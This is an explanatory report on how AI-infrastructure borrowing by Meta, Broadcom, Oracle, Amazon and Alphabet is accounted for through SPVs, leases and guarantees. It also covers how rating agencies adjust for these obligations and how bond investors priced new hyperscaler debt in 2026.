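A company that controls another business has to consolidate it, which means adding that business's assets and debts to its own. Control usually comes from owning most of the voting shares. That works badly for an SPV, which may have very little share capital and whose contracts settle most decisions in advance. FASB therefore has a separate test, in its Topic 810, for entities with too little equity to finance themselves without outside support. A company must consolidate such an entity if it has both:

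- the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance; and
- a duty to absorb losses, or a right to receive gains, that could be significant to the entity.

Meta clearly bears significant risk at Hyperion, through its 20% stake and its guarantee of about $28 billion. It leaves the venture's debt off its balance sheet on the grounds that it lacks the power to direct the activities that most affect the venture's financial performance. That is a matter of judgement. Meta designed the campus and took on the risk of cost overruns, which will affect whether the project makes money. But if Meta leaves, the venture's returns will depend on who rents or buys the campus next, and the majority owners presumably have the main say in that. An accountant who gave more weight to construction might disagree with Meta.

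Broadcom also bears significant risk in Big Sky, the SPV that leases chips to Anthropic, but it has few decisions to make while Anthropic pays its rent. After a default, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. Companies have to keep reviewing who makes the key decisions for an SPV, so a default might bring Big Sky's debt onto Broadcom's balance sheet just as its AI business was weakening.

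In August, Bank of America tested an extreme case in which nobody bought the chips and Broadcom had to consolidate all the debt of its financing platform. Wallstreetcn reported that Broadcom's debt, minus its cash, would rise from about 0.9 times EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) to about three times by the end of 2028. The bank thought this was still low enough for an investment-grade company.

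### When a lease becomes a liability

Once a lease begins, FASB's Topic 842, in effect for listed companies since 2019, requires the tenant to record the present value of the rent over the lease term. The term includes a renewal only if the tenant is "reasonably certain" to renew.

Meta will record a lease liability of about $10.7 billion when the whole Hyperion campus is ready, if it pays the $12.31 billion of rent for the first four years in equal yearly amounts and uses an interest rate of 6%. If it were reasonably certain to stay for 20 years at the same rent, it would have to record about $35 billion. The judgement about renewal therefore changes reported liabilities by around $25 billion.

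Anthropic is the tenant in the Broadcom deal, so Anthropic records the lease liability, which grows as the racks of chips arrive. Broadcom would record rent only if Anthropic defaulted and Broadcom took over the lease.

### When a guarantee becomes a liability

The lease rules also cover a tenant's guarantee of the property it rents. The tenant records only what it will probably owe, so Meta recorded nothing for Hyperion.

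Moody's has criticised how the rules on renewals and guarantees work together. According to 金融界's *AI债务风险比想象更高！科技巨头3000亿美元“表外担保”暗藏在脚注里* (2026), accountants usually take "reasonably certain" to mean a chance of at least 70%, and "probable" to mean more than 50%. Suppose the campus has lost value, so Meta will owe money under the guarantee if it leaves in 2033. On those thresholds, Meta would treat the decision whether to leave as follows:

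| Chance that Meta renews | Rent for the next lease | Payment under the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Recorded | Not recorded |
| 60% | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| 40% | Not recorded | Recorded |

If the chance of renewal were 60%, Meta's accounts would show neither the next four years' rent nor the cost of leaving outside the notes, although Meta would certainly face one of them. If the rent were again $12.3 billion and leaving cost $6 billion, the expected cost would be almost $10 billion. Most of that is rent, for which Meta would get the use of a data centre.

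The gap may be wider than Moody's suggests. FASB's rules define "probable" as likely to occur but give no percentage, and many US accountants take it to mean a chance of 70% or more. By that standard, Meta would record neither cost if the chance of renewal were between about 30% and 70%.

The rules link the two judgements in one way, because a tenant has to consider the cost of leaving when it decides how certain it is to renew. A $6 billion bill is a good reason to stay, so if Meta expected the campus to lose much of its value, it would find it harder to argue that it might well leave. Its accounting makes most sense if it expects the campus to hold its value.

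Moody's analysts David Gonzales and Alastair Drake noted that renewal depends partly on whether a hyperscaler wants to spend more on hardware, and that many renewals would therefore fail a strict test of reasonable certainty. Moody's warned that the disclosures might not show the whole picture and that reported liabilities were unlikely to reflect some reasonable scenarios.

#### A supplier's guarantee

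Broadcom isn't the tenant, so a different rule, Topic 460, generally applies to its guarantee. It treats a guarantor as taking on two obligations. The first is to stand ready to pay, which the guarantor must initially record at fair value even if it will probably never pay. The second is to make the payment if it comes due. Traditionally, a guarantor recorded this second obligation only when a loss became probable and it could reasonably estimate the amount. For many financial guarantees, newer rules on credit losses instead require companies to record the average loss they expect, however unlikely a default is.

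Both amounts can be small. If an insurer charged 1% a year for the same guarantee, and Broadcom's exposure averaged $15 billion over five years, its obligation to stand ready to pay would be valued at about $750 million.

Bank of America estimated that Broadcom would lose at most about $2.9 billion on the possible payment in the first deal, Wallstreetcn reported. The bank assumed that the chips lose 20% of their value each year and another 25% if Anthropic defaults. If the chance of default were 5%, a figure used here only for illustration, the expected loss would be $145 million. Broadcom would record about $900 million in total, or 3% of its $29 billion maximum exposure. It would probably list this amount under other liabilities, so its reported debt would not change.

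Broadcom's report for the quarter to 3 May did not record even that, because the guarantee came after the quarter ended. 金融界 reported that Broadcom considered a loss unlikely because of the equipment's resale value and the profits it expected leading AI developers to make.

### How rating agencies adjust the accounts

Rating agencies start with a company's published accounts and add obligations that they think behave like debt. After Broadcom's first deal, S&P said it would include the guarantee in its adjusted measure of Broadcom's debt, 龙 reported. S&P called the guarantee a "debt-like obligation" that would have a "modestly negative impact" on Broadcom's credit, according to Newsquawk's *Broadcom (AVGO) reportedly backs a USD 35bln AI chip order*.

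A rating agency can count the whole amount guaranteed or only the loss it would expect in a bad scenario, and the two figures are very different. Bank of America calculated both for Broadcom.

| | First deal, at its peak in September 2027 | Whole platform, mid-2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt that Broadcom guarantees | $26 billion | $370 billion |
| Broadcom's loss if every customer defaults | $2.9 billion | $42 billion |

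The bank expected Broadcom's own debt to be 0.8 times EBITDA in 2026. Broadcom owed $66.7 billion in May, which implies EBITDA of roughly $83 billion. Counting the first deal in full would raise the ratio to about 1.1, while counting only the loss would barely change it. If S&P counted the whole platform, the ratio would be about 5.3 using the full amount and 1.3 using only the loss.

Broadcom should earn far more by 2029, so neither number is a forecast. But S&P's choice of method, which matters little for one deal, could decide Broadcom's rating if the platform grows as planned. Bank of America said S&P was leaning towards treating the guarantees as debt but might switch to scenario analysis as the platform expanded.

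Counting the full amount of a guarantee assumes that the chips are worthless, which is usually too harsh. The loss estimate depends on a resale price that nobody can check, because these custom chips have no established second-hand market. An agency could reasonably count an amount between the two.

Moody's was more concerned about companies making many such deals in a short time, which it described in a report as the main risk. It thought a large increase in Broadcom's guarantees would reduce the company's financial flexibility, even if its ordinary debt stayed low.

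Broadcom's total exposure depends on how often it guarantees new debt. If it guaranteed $30 billion once a year, and each SPV repaid its debt evenly over five years, the total outstanding would never exceed $90 billion. With a new $30 billion deal every quarter, it would reach $315 billion.

These warnings came while the guarantors' ratings were strong. S&P had raised Broadcom to A- in September 2025 because of its AI sales (*S&P Global Ratings upgrades Broadcom to ’A-’ on AI momentum*, 2025) and given it a positive outlook. By August 2026 all three main agencies had positive outlooks on Broadcom, but Bank of America thought the platform put those outlooks at risk.

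That month, Moody's confirmed Nvidia's Aa1 rating, one step below the highest, also with a positive outlook. It cited about $106 billion of cash and securities and adjusted debt of only 0.2 times EBITDA. It expected Nvidia's exposure to guarantees to peak in 2031, 金融界 reported.

KBRA, a smaller agency, recommended analysing fixed obligations, commitments to buy capacity and contingent support separately, which seems more useful than a single total. It found that six of the seven AI companies it examined had debt and leases below 1.5 times EBITDA, but that their new commitments were reducing their future flexibility. Moody's September total for five hyperscalers combined all three kinds. All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026) put that total at about $2.8 trillion, up from $350 billion in 2023.

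Negative cash flow may affect the hyperscalers' ratings sooner than guarantees do. S&P Global Ratings forecast in *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) that all six companies it classed as hyperscalers would spend more cash than they generated in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029.

### How a guarantee lifts an SPV's notes to investment grade

The guarantee also raises the rating of the SPV's notes, because lenders would lose money only if both the tenant and the guarantor failed.

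Suppose a young AI company has a 10% chance of defaulting on its lease within five years, and a large chipmaker has a 0.5% chance of being unable to pay on its guarantee. The chance of both would be 0.05% if the two events were unrelated, and 0.5% if the chipmaker would fail only in a slump that had already ruined the AI company. In either case, the notes would be far less likely to default than the AI company, as long as the guarantee covered the whole shortfall.

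This is how the senior notes in Broadcom's deal got an investment-grade rating, even though they fund chips that Anthropic uses. S&P rated Hyperion's notes one step below Meta itself, which makes sense because a conditional, capped guarantee is not quite as good as a direct loan to Meta. The link also works in reverse, as S&P showed in October when it changed its outlook on Meta and its SPVs.

### Why S&P downgraded Oracle

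Oracle had given far smaller guarantees than Meta or Broadcom, but its downgrade by S&P shows how commitments outside reported debt can affect a rating. On 9 July 2026, a year after putting Oracle on a negative outlook, S&P lowered the company from BBB to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, with a stable outlook.

The immediate reason was Oracle's planned capital expenditure of $90 billion to $95 billion for the financial year ending in May 2027, compared with the $60 billion S&P had expected. According to PPC Land, S&P said it had "underestimated the scale of the investments" Oracle needed. S&P now expected Oracle to spend nearly $42 billion more cash than it generated that year, up from an earlier forecast of $24 billion.

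S&P expected Oracle's adjusted debt to be around 4.5 times EBITDA, down from its earlier forecast of 4.8, partly because Oracle was selling shares to raise money. That was still above the limit of four that S&P had set for a BBB rating. Euronext put the ratio at about 4.3 on Oracle's reported numbers, compared with less than one for each of the other four hyperscalers.

PPC Land reported that S&P had also added $260 billion of leases that had not begun and $13 billion of purchase commitments, mostly for electricity. S&P can't have counted the full $273 billion in its ratio, because Oracle reported $129.5 billion of debt and about $30 billion of EBITDA, and the ratio would have risen above 13. S&P probably treated the leases as a separate risk or planned to count them as they began.

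Those leases are especially risky because Oracle depends so much on one customer, OpenAI, which accounted for about half of the $638 billion of future revenue that Oracle had under contract. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would still owe rent on data centres and might have to find new customers at lower prices. According to S&P, Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use some of their spare capacity themselves, but Oracle has much less computing work of its own (reported by 董 in *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*).

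Moody's had reached a similar view in 2025. *Moody's revises Oracle's outlook to negative amid AI expansion* reported the agency's concern about the speed and possible scale of Oracle's investment, although Oracle had said it would build only after customers had placed orders. Such orders keep Oracle from building capacity that no customer has ordered, but they don't protect it if a customer later fails to pay.

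S&P said it could downgrade Oracle again if:

- adjusted debt stayed above 4.5 times EBITDA;
- Oracle no longer seemed likely to generate spare cash by its 2029 financial year; or
- S&P became more pessimistic about Oracle's AI strategy or the AI industry.

Oracle was very close to the debt limit from the start. Another S&P downgrade would take its rating below investment grade, and some funds would then have to sell its bonds.

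Koharki, an accounting professor at Purdue University, argued in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* (2026) that Oracle should already be rated below investment grade. Koharki quoted S&P analysts as saying on a call that Oracle's financial ratios were not those of an investment-grade company, and that they were giving it time to prove its business case. S&P expected cash flow to improve in the third, fourth and fifth years of Oracle's contracts.

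Koharki also objected that S&P's forecasts showed Oracle's debt rising by 412% between 2022 and 2028 but its interest costs by only 271%, which would require much lower interest rates. The gap doesn't necessarily require lower rates, because debt added late in a year adds little interest that year, and S&P's adjusted debt can include obligations that don't appear in interest costs.

The broader criticism is harder to answer because S&P was relying on cash that Oracle had not yet earned. JPMorgan continued to recommend Oracle's bonds after the downgrade, 金融界 reported, because it thought they were good value compared with other hyperscalers' bonds.

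### Gaming the system, or financing in the open

Mariya Entina of DoubleLine complained that companies were gaming the system, in their ratings as much as in their accounts. How fair that is depends on the rating agency's method. If S&P adds the whole guarantee to Broadcom's debt, Broadcom gains no advantage in its S&P rating, though its published accounts still look better than if it had borrowed the money itself. If an agency counts only a small estimated loss, Broadcom can guarantee a large amount of borrowing with little effect on its rating. That treatment may be right if the chips keep their value, but it gives Broadcom a reason to prefer guarantees to ordinary debt.

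The Guardian's *Is there a pending AI 'debt bomb' crisis?* (2026) argued that there was little cause for alarm, as did John Lloyd, who thought the companies were financing these obligations, not hiding them. The Guardian columnist, a former accountant, recalled that in the 1980s biotechnology companies such as Centocor had paid for drug research through partnerships that stayed off their balance sheets. Some of the drugs failed, but there was no market panic. The column argued that data centres are safer than drug research because the building remains if a project fails, and that companies now disclose much more.

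But the biotechnology partnerships raised only hundreds of millions of dollars, too little for their failure to have done much damage to the bond market. According to the column, only 1.4% of North American data-centre space was vacant, a record low. That makes a payment unlikely soon, but the guarantees run for years and matter most when space is plentiful.

Companies disclose the guarantees, but sometimes in little detail. Broadcom described its $29 billion promise in four sentences near the end of the notes to its accounts, without naming Anthropic or the investors. The note gave the maximum exposure, the length of the leases and roughly what would happen after a default. It did not give the chips' expected resale value or the amount at risk in each year, which an investor would need to estimate a loss.

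Investors therefore can't easily work out what the obligations are worth, and Entina's worry about financial engineering is strongest on that point.

### The comparison with Enron

Enron, a US energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had wrongly left SPVs out of its accounts. At the time, a company could generally keep an SPV off its balance sheet if outside investors provided at least 3% of the SPV's capital and bore the risk of losing it. Enron broke even that rule, and it used its own shares to support SPVs that supposedly protected it against investment losses. Its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, made millions from partnerships that did business with Enron.

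Regulators and lawmakers then changed the rules in several steps:

- In 2002 FASB required companies to record the fair value of many guarantees from the start. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which led the SEC to require more disclosure of off-balance-sheet arrangements.
- In 2003 FASB replaced the 3% convention. Whoever would bear most of an SPV's expected losses, or receive most of its gains, generally had to consolidate it.
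- In 2009, after the financial crisis, FASB introduced the current test, which requires both power and significant risk or reward.

Atlas SP Partners' $0.8 billion of equity in Big Sky is about 2.3% of the SPV's funding. If nothing else counted as equity, the deal would have failed the 3% test that Enron abused. Under today's rules, so little equity means companies must apply the test of power and risk, but it doesn't by itself force anyone to consolidate the SPV.

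The 2003 rule might also have required Meta to consolidate the venture even without controlling it, because Meta's guarantee covers much of the possible fall in Hyperion's value. The current test makes it harder to avoid consolidation by adjusting a forecast of losses, but a company can take on a lot of risk without consolidating as long as somebody else makes the main decisions.

The Guardian column rejected the Enron comparison because today's obligations are disclosed, but Enron's notes also mentioned deals with partnerships run by one of its senior officers, in language that few readers could follow. The stronger differences are that Meta and Broadcom state the most they could lose, that independent investment firms own most of the equity in their SPVs, and that the money pays for real buildings and chips. None of the evidence about these deals points to fraud like Enron's, though investors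 could still lose a lot of money on them.

Some rule changes since Enron have made these obligations easier to find, but in 2020 the SEC stopped requiring annual reports to include a separate section on off-balance-sheet arrangements and a table of contractual obligations. Companies still have to discuss material commitments, but they can do so in different places, which makes companies harder to compare.

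Bank of America expected investors and rating agencies to press Broadcom for more detail and to ask whether it should record more of its guarantees as liabilities. The Federal Reserve doesn't write accounting rules, but it added a section on data-centre borrowing to its financial stability report in November 2026. Lichtenberg found nothing comparable in the previous five editions. Michael Barr warned that a lack of transparency could make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides."

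## How investors set the price of new AI bonds

Bond investors have to decide what a company's debt is worth every time it sells new bonds, whereas a rating agency may change its view of the company once or twice a year. In the summer of 2026, investors began asking AI companies for noticeably more interest.

### How a bond sale works

A large company can sell $25 billion of bonds in a day. It hires a group of banks, which first give investors price guidance, a suggested spread over government bond yields for each maturity. Investors reply with orders. If the orders far exceed the amount for sale, the banks lower (or "tighten") the spread, and some investors reduce or cancel their orders. The banks stop when a lower spread would drive away too many buyers. They add the final spread to the current government bond yield to set the new bond's yield. They then divide the bonds among the buyers,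 and trading begins almost at once.

Orders for Amazon's $15 billion bond sale in November 2025 peaked near $80 billion, and the spread on the 40-year notes fell from about 115 basis points in the guidance to about 85 in the final terms, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Sells $15 Billion in First U.S. Dollar Bonds in Three Years*. On $2 billion of those notes, the 30-basis-point drop saves Amazon $6 million a year, or $240 million over 40 years.

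Analysts gauge demand by order coverage, the value of orders divided by the value of bonds sold. Coverage of Amazon's November 2025 bond sale peaked at more than five times. When Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds in July 2026, orders peaked at about $62 billion, or 2.5 times the amount sold. The banks then trimmed the spread, and final orders came to roughly $41 billion, or 1.6 times, according to The Next Web's *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn* (2026).

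Press reports used both numbers for the July sale. J.P. Morgan Asset Management gave a third number, 1.4 times, for the first "surprise" hyperscaler sale of the second half of the year. It did not name the company but probably meant Amazon, whose sale Bank of America had also called a surprise.

Coverage tends to exaggerate changes in demand. A fund that wants $50 million of bonds and expects to receive a quarter of what it asks for will order $200 million. If it expects to receive half, it will order only $100 million, although it still wants $50 million. Coverage could therefore fall from four times to two without any investor losing interest. The interest rate the company ends up paying is better evidence of demand.

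### What a concession costs

Investors compare a new bond with the company's existing ones. If Amazon's ten-year bonds trade at a spread of 100 basis points and the company sells new ones at 115, the extra 15 basis points are the new-issue concession. Without it, many investors would have little reason to buy the new bonds instead of the old ones.

A concession of 15 basis points on $25 billion of bonds costs the company $37.5 million a year, or $375 million over ten years. Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion on capital projects in 2026, so a concession of this size would hardly change its plans.

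The higher spread on the new bonds matters more to investors who already own Amazon's bonds. If the old bonds fall in price until they offer the same spread, a ten-year bond loses about $11 for every $1,000 invested and a 40-year bond about $22. The longer bond loses more because its buyer has locked in the lower rate for longer.

The concession is separate from the tightening during a sale. Banks usually set the guidance high enough to leave room for a cut, so a new bond's spread can fall by 30 basis points in a day and still end up above the spread on the company's older bonds.

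Late in 2025, Alphabet and Meta paid 10 to 15 basis points more on new bonds than on their existing debt (Janus Henderson, 2025). In a discussion published in August, Zach Ablon of Goldman Sachs's credit sales desk described concessions, as this extra yield is called, of only two or three basis points before the market weakened in 2026 and as much as 20 on one very large hyperscaler deal (Goldman Sachs, 2026).

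Amazon offered the extra 18 to 21 basis points in July only on its longest bonds, according to *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (Ma, 2026). Of the eight sets of notes Amazon sold that day, those due in 2056 or 2066 totaled $6.25 billion, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that represented Amazon. An extra 20 basis points on those notes alone would cost Amazon $12.5 million a year, compared with $50 million a year on the whole sale.

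### Weaker demand in the summer

Investor demand for new bonds was strong in the first half of 2026. Orders for US investment-grade bonds averaged about 4.1 times the amount on offer in the first ten weeks, according to Bloomberg data cited by Treasury & Risk (2026). J.P. Morgan Asset Management put the average for hyperscalers' bonds at 3.5 to 4.5 times in the first half, so demand for them was about as strong as for investment-grade bonds overall.

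Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, calculated that the hyperscalers' coverage had fallen from nearly five times in February to below two by July. Over the same months, coverage for all investment-grade bonds fell by only about half a point, Ma reported. Apollo also finances AI companies through private deals, which look more attractive to borrowers when the public market is struggling, but Slok's figures are consistent with the others.

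SpaceX's bond sale in June may have put some buyers off. The company sold $25 billion of bonds just days after listing its shares. Neuberger Berman's *How SpaceX and AI Spending Are Reshaping Investment Grade Credit* cited strong demand for the deal as a sign that investors would buy such debt at the right price. But by mid-July the bonds had fallen so far that their yields were comparable to those of junk bonds. SpaceX's shares had also dropped 45% from their peak, so investors were probably reconsidering the company as well as the supply of bonds.

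JPMorgan's strategists wrote in early August that Amazon's new bonds had also traded poorly after the July sale. This makes the next sale harder, because an investor who has just watched two large deals fall in price has good reason to wait or ask for a bigger concession.

JPMorgan estimated that investors had to absorb about $75 billion of additional bonds in June and July. Some hyperscalers' spreads widened by around 15 basis points, then partly recovered in the first week of August. Erica Spear, who led the research, thought investors were worried mainly about how many more bonds were coming and much less about whether the companies could repay them, 金融界 reported.

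The hyperscalers' average spread rose much more over the full year to 20 August, from 44 to 105 basis points. That average includes Oracle, whose spreads JPMorgan described as close to junk levels after the company was downgraded. If Oracle's spread were 185 basis points and the other four companies' spreads were 85 each, the average would be 105. The typical hyperscaler's spread may therefore have risen by much less than 61 basis points.

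Investors were particularly reluctant to lend for 30 years or more. In the first quarter, about 15 insurers would each order at least $50 million of the 30-year bonds in a large AI financing, Ablon said. By the end of the second quarter, about half as many did. AI companies had sold 40% of investment-grade bonds with maturities of 15 years or more, so insurers had plenty to choose from. A lender can be confident about Amazon's next five years but have very little idea about its next 30. Ablon pointed out that the company was selling books online 30 years ago.

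### JPMorgan's view that the right price will bring buyers

Matthias Reschke of JPMorgan told Bloomberg TV in August that the right price would bring buyers. He put the premium on hyperscaler bonds over other US corporate debt at about 55 basis points. Prime reported that he also expected some of the new AI bonds to go to Europe.

JPMorgan earns fees from these sales. It was one of four lead banks on Amazon's July deal, and Prime noted that it was among the banks that ran most of the hyperscalers' sales in European currencies. IFR described the fees on such deals as potentially highly lucrative. A bank collects its fee when the sale goes through, whatever the spread, so it gains if investors believe the market is open to new deals. Goldman Sachs, another of the four banks, has the same incentive, although its analysts were more cautious about how much debt investors could take.

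The 55 basis points look high beside the figures in KSL's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*, published on 22 September. Goldman Sachs put the average spread of AI-related issuers at about 115 basis points, only 37 more than the 78 for an ICE BofA index of the whole investment-grade market. The index includes the hyperscalers, but they make up about 5% of the market, so leaving them out would lower its spread by only about two basis points. Reschke may have compared bonds with similar maturities or ratings, which would give a larger gap because most hyperscalers have better ratings than the average company. Russell Brownback of the investment firm BlackRock said some AI borrowers with AA ratings were paying spreads closer to those of BBB companies.

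An extra 55 basis points looks more generous to an investor who will keep the bond until it matures than to a fund that has to report its returns every year. If the spread on a ten-year bond widens by about eight basis points within a year, the fall in price cancels that year's extra interest. Some hyperscalers' spreads had widened by about twice that in June and July. An investor who agreed with Reschke that the premium was substantial, and who did not fear default, could therefore still prefer to wait.

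### PIMCO's comparison of dollar and euro bonds

Spreads can widen because there are too many bonds or because investors have become less sure that the company will repay. PIMCO tried to separate these two causes. *The AI Split Between U.S. Dollar and Euro Investment Grade* (Karoui, 2026) compared bonds that Amazon and Alphabet had sold in euros with their dollar bonds, matched by duration, a measure of how much a bond's price moves when its yield changes.

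A change in a company's ability to repay should affect its dollar and euro bonds about equally. But the supply of new bonds was much larger in dollars. By 4 August, the hyperscalers had added nearly $120 billion of bonds to the main dollar index in 2026, after repayments, but only about €22 billion to the euro index. Their bonds made up nearly 5% of the dollar market and 1.2% of the euro market.

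Karoui tracked how far the spreads had moved since March. Spreads on both groups of bonds widened in the spring and later narrowed, but the dollar bonds generally did worse. He concluded that investors in the dollar market were tiring of the supply of new bonds.

Suppose the spread on Amazon's dollar bonds rises by 30 basis points and the spread on its euro bonds rises by 18. The 12-point difference probably has little to do with Amazon's finances, because holders of both bonds are exposed to the same company. But the 18-point rise common to both could come from investors' doubts about Amazon's spending, or from their fear that it will soon sell many more bonds in euros too. The comparison can therefore show that the supply of dollar bonds mattered, but it can't rule out an effect from credit risk.

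Other differences between the two markets could also affect the gap. J.P. Morgan Asset Management noted that European pension funds and insurers need very long bonds to match the payments they have promised. Alphabet sold a 100-year bond in sterling in February and received orders for nearly ten times the £1 billion on offer. Dollar investors also already own more hyperscaler debt, so the same bad news about AI might make them sell more of it. Part of the gap would then come from supply and credit risk together, and comparing prices could not neatly separate the two.

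Amazon and Alphabet are also among the strongest borrowers in the sector, so investors can learn little from their bonds about Oracle's bonds, or about notes issued by a special-purpose vehicle that depends on one AI developer's rent.

Karoui also measured what share of each market had done unusually badly. In late July, spreads on nearly 6% of the dollar market, weighted by duration, had widened by at least 30 basis points more than the index over two months. That was the highest share since the tariff shock of April 2025, though it fell to about 3% by early August. The euro share barely moved. The dollar market's average spread stayed low throughout, so the average alone would not have revealed the trouble.

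PIMCO owned a lot of AI debt, including Hyperion bonds, and an owner would rather believe in a temporary glut than a decline in credit quality. Still, Karoui's explanation fits the prices better than worry about Amazon or Alphabet alone.

### Is there room for another $1.7 trillion?

JPMorgan estimated in August that the hyperscalers could sell another $1.7 trillion of high-grade debt before investors became more worried about lending too much to a few companies. Stephanie Aliaga of its fund-management arm estimated on 1 September that six hyperscalers could add about $1.5 trillion of debt without obvious strain on their finances, according to 金融界's *AI基建“烧钱”或达5.5万亿美元* (2026).

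Aliaga was describing how much the companies could afford to owe, not how much investors are willing to hold. Goldman Sachs gave separate figures for the two, about $2 trillion for what the companies' finances could support and $510 billion for what the dollar bond market could absorb. JPMorgan's $1.7 trillion seems to estimate the same thing as Goldman's $510 billion, but it is more than three times as large.

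According to Goldman, no US bank had more than $175 billion of bonds in the main dollar index or made up more than 2.3% of it, which implies an index of roughly $7.6 trillion. The hyperscalers' 5% share was therefore about $380 billion. If they added $1.7 trillion in dollar bonds and nothing else changed, they would owe about $2.1 trillion in an index of $9.3 trillion. That is 22%, close to the 21% or so that Neuberger Berman gave for the entire banking sector. The five companies' average share would be about twice that of the largest bank.

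Investors might accept that at a high enough yield, but it would greatly change how they spread their risk. More likely, JPMorgan's estimate depends on the companies raising much of the money in other currencies, or on a market that keeps growing. In the September data that KSL reported, Goldman Sachs expected the hyperscalers to sell $420 billion of debt in 2027, up 60% from 2026. At that rate, $510 billion of room would last a little over a year, and $1.7 trillion about four years.

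JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs also disagreed about why insurers had become cautious. JPMorgan wrote that the wider spreads were "not a reflection of insurers already hitting issuer risk limits", as quoted in *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI*. Ablon thought those limits were probably part of the reason. In September, Loren Moran of the fund manager Wellington said some institutions were nearing their limits once they counted the debt of related data-centre vehicles with the parent company's.

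A company's guarantees can reduce how many of its ordinary bonds an investor will buy. Suppose an insurer will lend no more than $1 billion to Meta. It owns $600 million of Meta's bonds and $300 million of notes from the special-purpose vehicle (SPV) that financed Meta's Hyperion data center. If it treats the SPV as a separate borrower, it can buy another $400 million of Meta's bonds. If it counts the notes as Meta's debt, because Meta pays the rent and guarantees the property's value, it can buy only another $100 million, even though Meta's reported debt is the same.

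Weaker borrowers were having more trouble. Fu and Gaw (2026) reported in August, in *Debt markets preach caution on AI as bubble worries grow*, that Barclays had found that spreads on AI data-centre debt had widened by more than 100 basis points since June. At the end of July, the cloud company CoreWeave had to improve the terms of a $2.6 billion loan to attract enough lenders. Ablon said 17 of about 23 data-centre joint-venture deals were trading at wider spreads than when investors first bought them.

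JPMorgan called the sell-off an orderly repricing and noted that securitised data-centre debt, which packages income from completed sites into bonds, had held up better. CoreWeave still got its loan. But data-centre spreads rose several times as much as those of the hyperscalers, and supply alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Investors seem to have worried that borrowers less able to survive a slump might not repay them.

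### A split market in September

By September, investors were treating AI bonds differently from other corporate bonds. Alphabet had needed a large concession to complete a sale in August, according to the bank BNY. A few weeks later, the insurance broker Aon sold $13.5 billion of bonds to pay for an acquisition and drew $65 billion of orders. The spread on its 30-year bonds narrowed by 35 basis points during the sale. Moran said some investors with cash to spend increasingly preferred to spend it outside AI.

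Amazon raised £4.25 billion in its first sterling bond sale on 9 September, slightly more than expected, and final orders exceeded £10.65 billion (Bahceli, 2026, *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first sterling bond sale*).

| Sale | Amount sold | Orders | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, November 2025 | $15 billion | Nearly $80 billion at the peak | 5.3 |
| Amazon, July 2026 | $25 billion | $62 billion at the peak, $41 billion at the end | 2.5, then 1.6 |
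| Amazon in sterling, September 2026 | £4.25 billion | Over £10.65 billion at the end | 2.5 |
| Aon, September 2026 | $13.5 billion | $65 billion | 4.8 |

Amazon's final coverage was higher in sterling than in dollars, which is consistent with Karoui's view that the dollar market was the most crowded. But the sterling sale was less than a quarter the size of the dollar sale, so it was much easier to fill.

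The sterling sale seemed to contradict a July report in The Next Web that Amazon had told its banks it did not plan to issue any more debt in 2026. It fits the looser promise described in TTNews' *Latest Amazon bond demand cools after March debt sale* (2026), which said Amazon had met its needs in dollars and would sell more only if a good opportunity arose.

Investors worry about unexpected bond sales because they can lower the value of bonds they have just bought. Nick Elfner of Breckinridge Capital Advisors said that borrowers who returned after a few months, often at wider spreads, could undermine confidence and end up paying more. Amanda Lynam of Goldman Sachs thought a firm commitment to stay out of the market for a few quarters could help a lot. Borrowers will find it hard to make that commitment while their spending plans keep growing.

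### Sales from late October to early December

Meta returned to the market soon after its third-quarter results, as JPMorgan had predicted in August. S&P had just changed its outlook on the company to negative. On 3 November Meta announced a $15 billion sale of dollar bonds in five parts. The next day, according to Business Standard's *Meta kicks off first euro bond sale* (2026), it began taking orders for its first euro bonds, with maturities from four to 38 years.

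When hyperscalers borrow in euros, the dollar market has less of their debt to absorb, but their bonds also become less scarce in Europe. If that widens euro spreads, the gap that Karoui found could close without benefiting holders of dollar bonds.

On 12 November Alphabet sold its first bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars. Early orders came to about US$5 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026). That total included orders from the banks arranging the sale, so it overstates demand from other investors.

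Alphabet's bonds yielded between 2.5% and 5.2%, with the ten-year Hong Kong dollar bonds paying the most, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Prices First Hong Kong and Singapore Dollar Bond Sales* (2026). All the Hong Kong dollar bonds paid at least 4.35%, so the lowest yields were on the Singapore dollar bonds, presumably because interest rates in Singapore were lower. These lower yields don't mean that investors there thought Alphabet was safer.

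At the end of November, Matt Brill, who manages investment-grade bonds at Invesco, estimated in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026) that Alphabet had borrowed about $35 billion of its roughly $80 billion in 2026 in foreign currencies, and Amazon about $36 billion of its $99 billion. He put the average spread for the whole US investment-grade market in the high 70s of basis points, about where it had been in September, so the heavy supply of AI bonds had not yet made borrowing noticeably more expensive for other companies. High government bond yields helped, because a pension fund that needs to earn 5% a year may not mind how little of that comes from the spread.

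The hyperscalers' debt had grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, but their annual EBITDA had also grown, by $323 billion, and Brill expected them to need less new borrowing from 2028. Even so, he was holding back cash to invest "as the market continues to cheapen". Lon Erickson of Thornburg Investment Management had said in September that many investors were doing the same.

If enough investors wait for wider spreads, their waiting will help to widen them. But these investors intend to spend their cash once the bonds are cheap enough, which limits how far spreads can widen. That supports Reschke's claim that there is a price at which investors will buy, though it doesn't show how high the spread might have to be. Buyers could also return if the AI companies cut their spending. Ablon thought hyperscaler bonds might rally if capital expenditure slowed, even if the shares of companies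 that supply the data centres fell.

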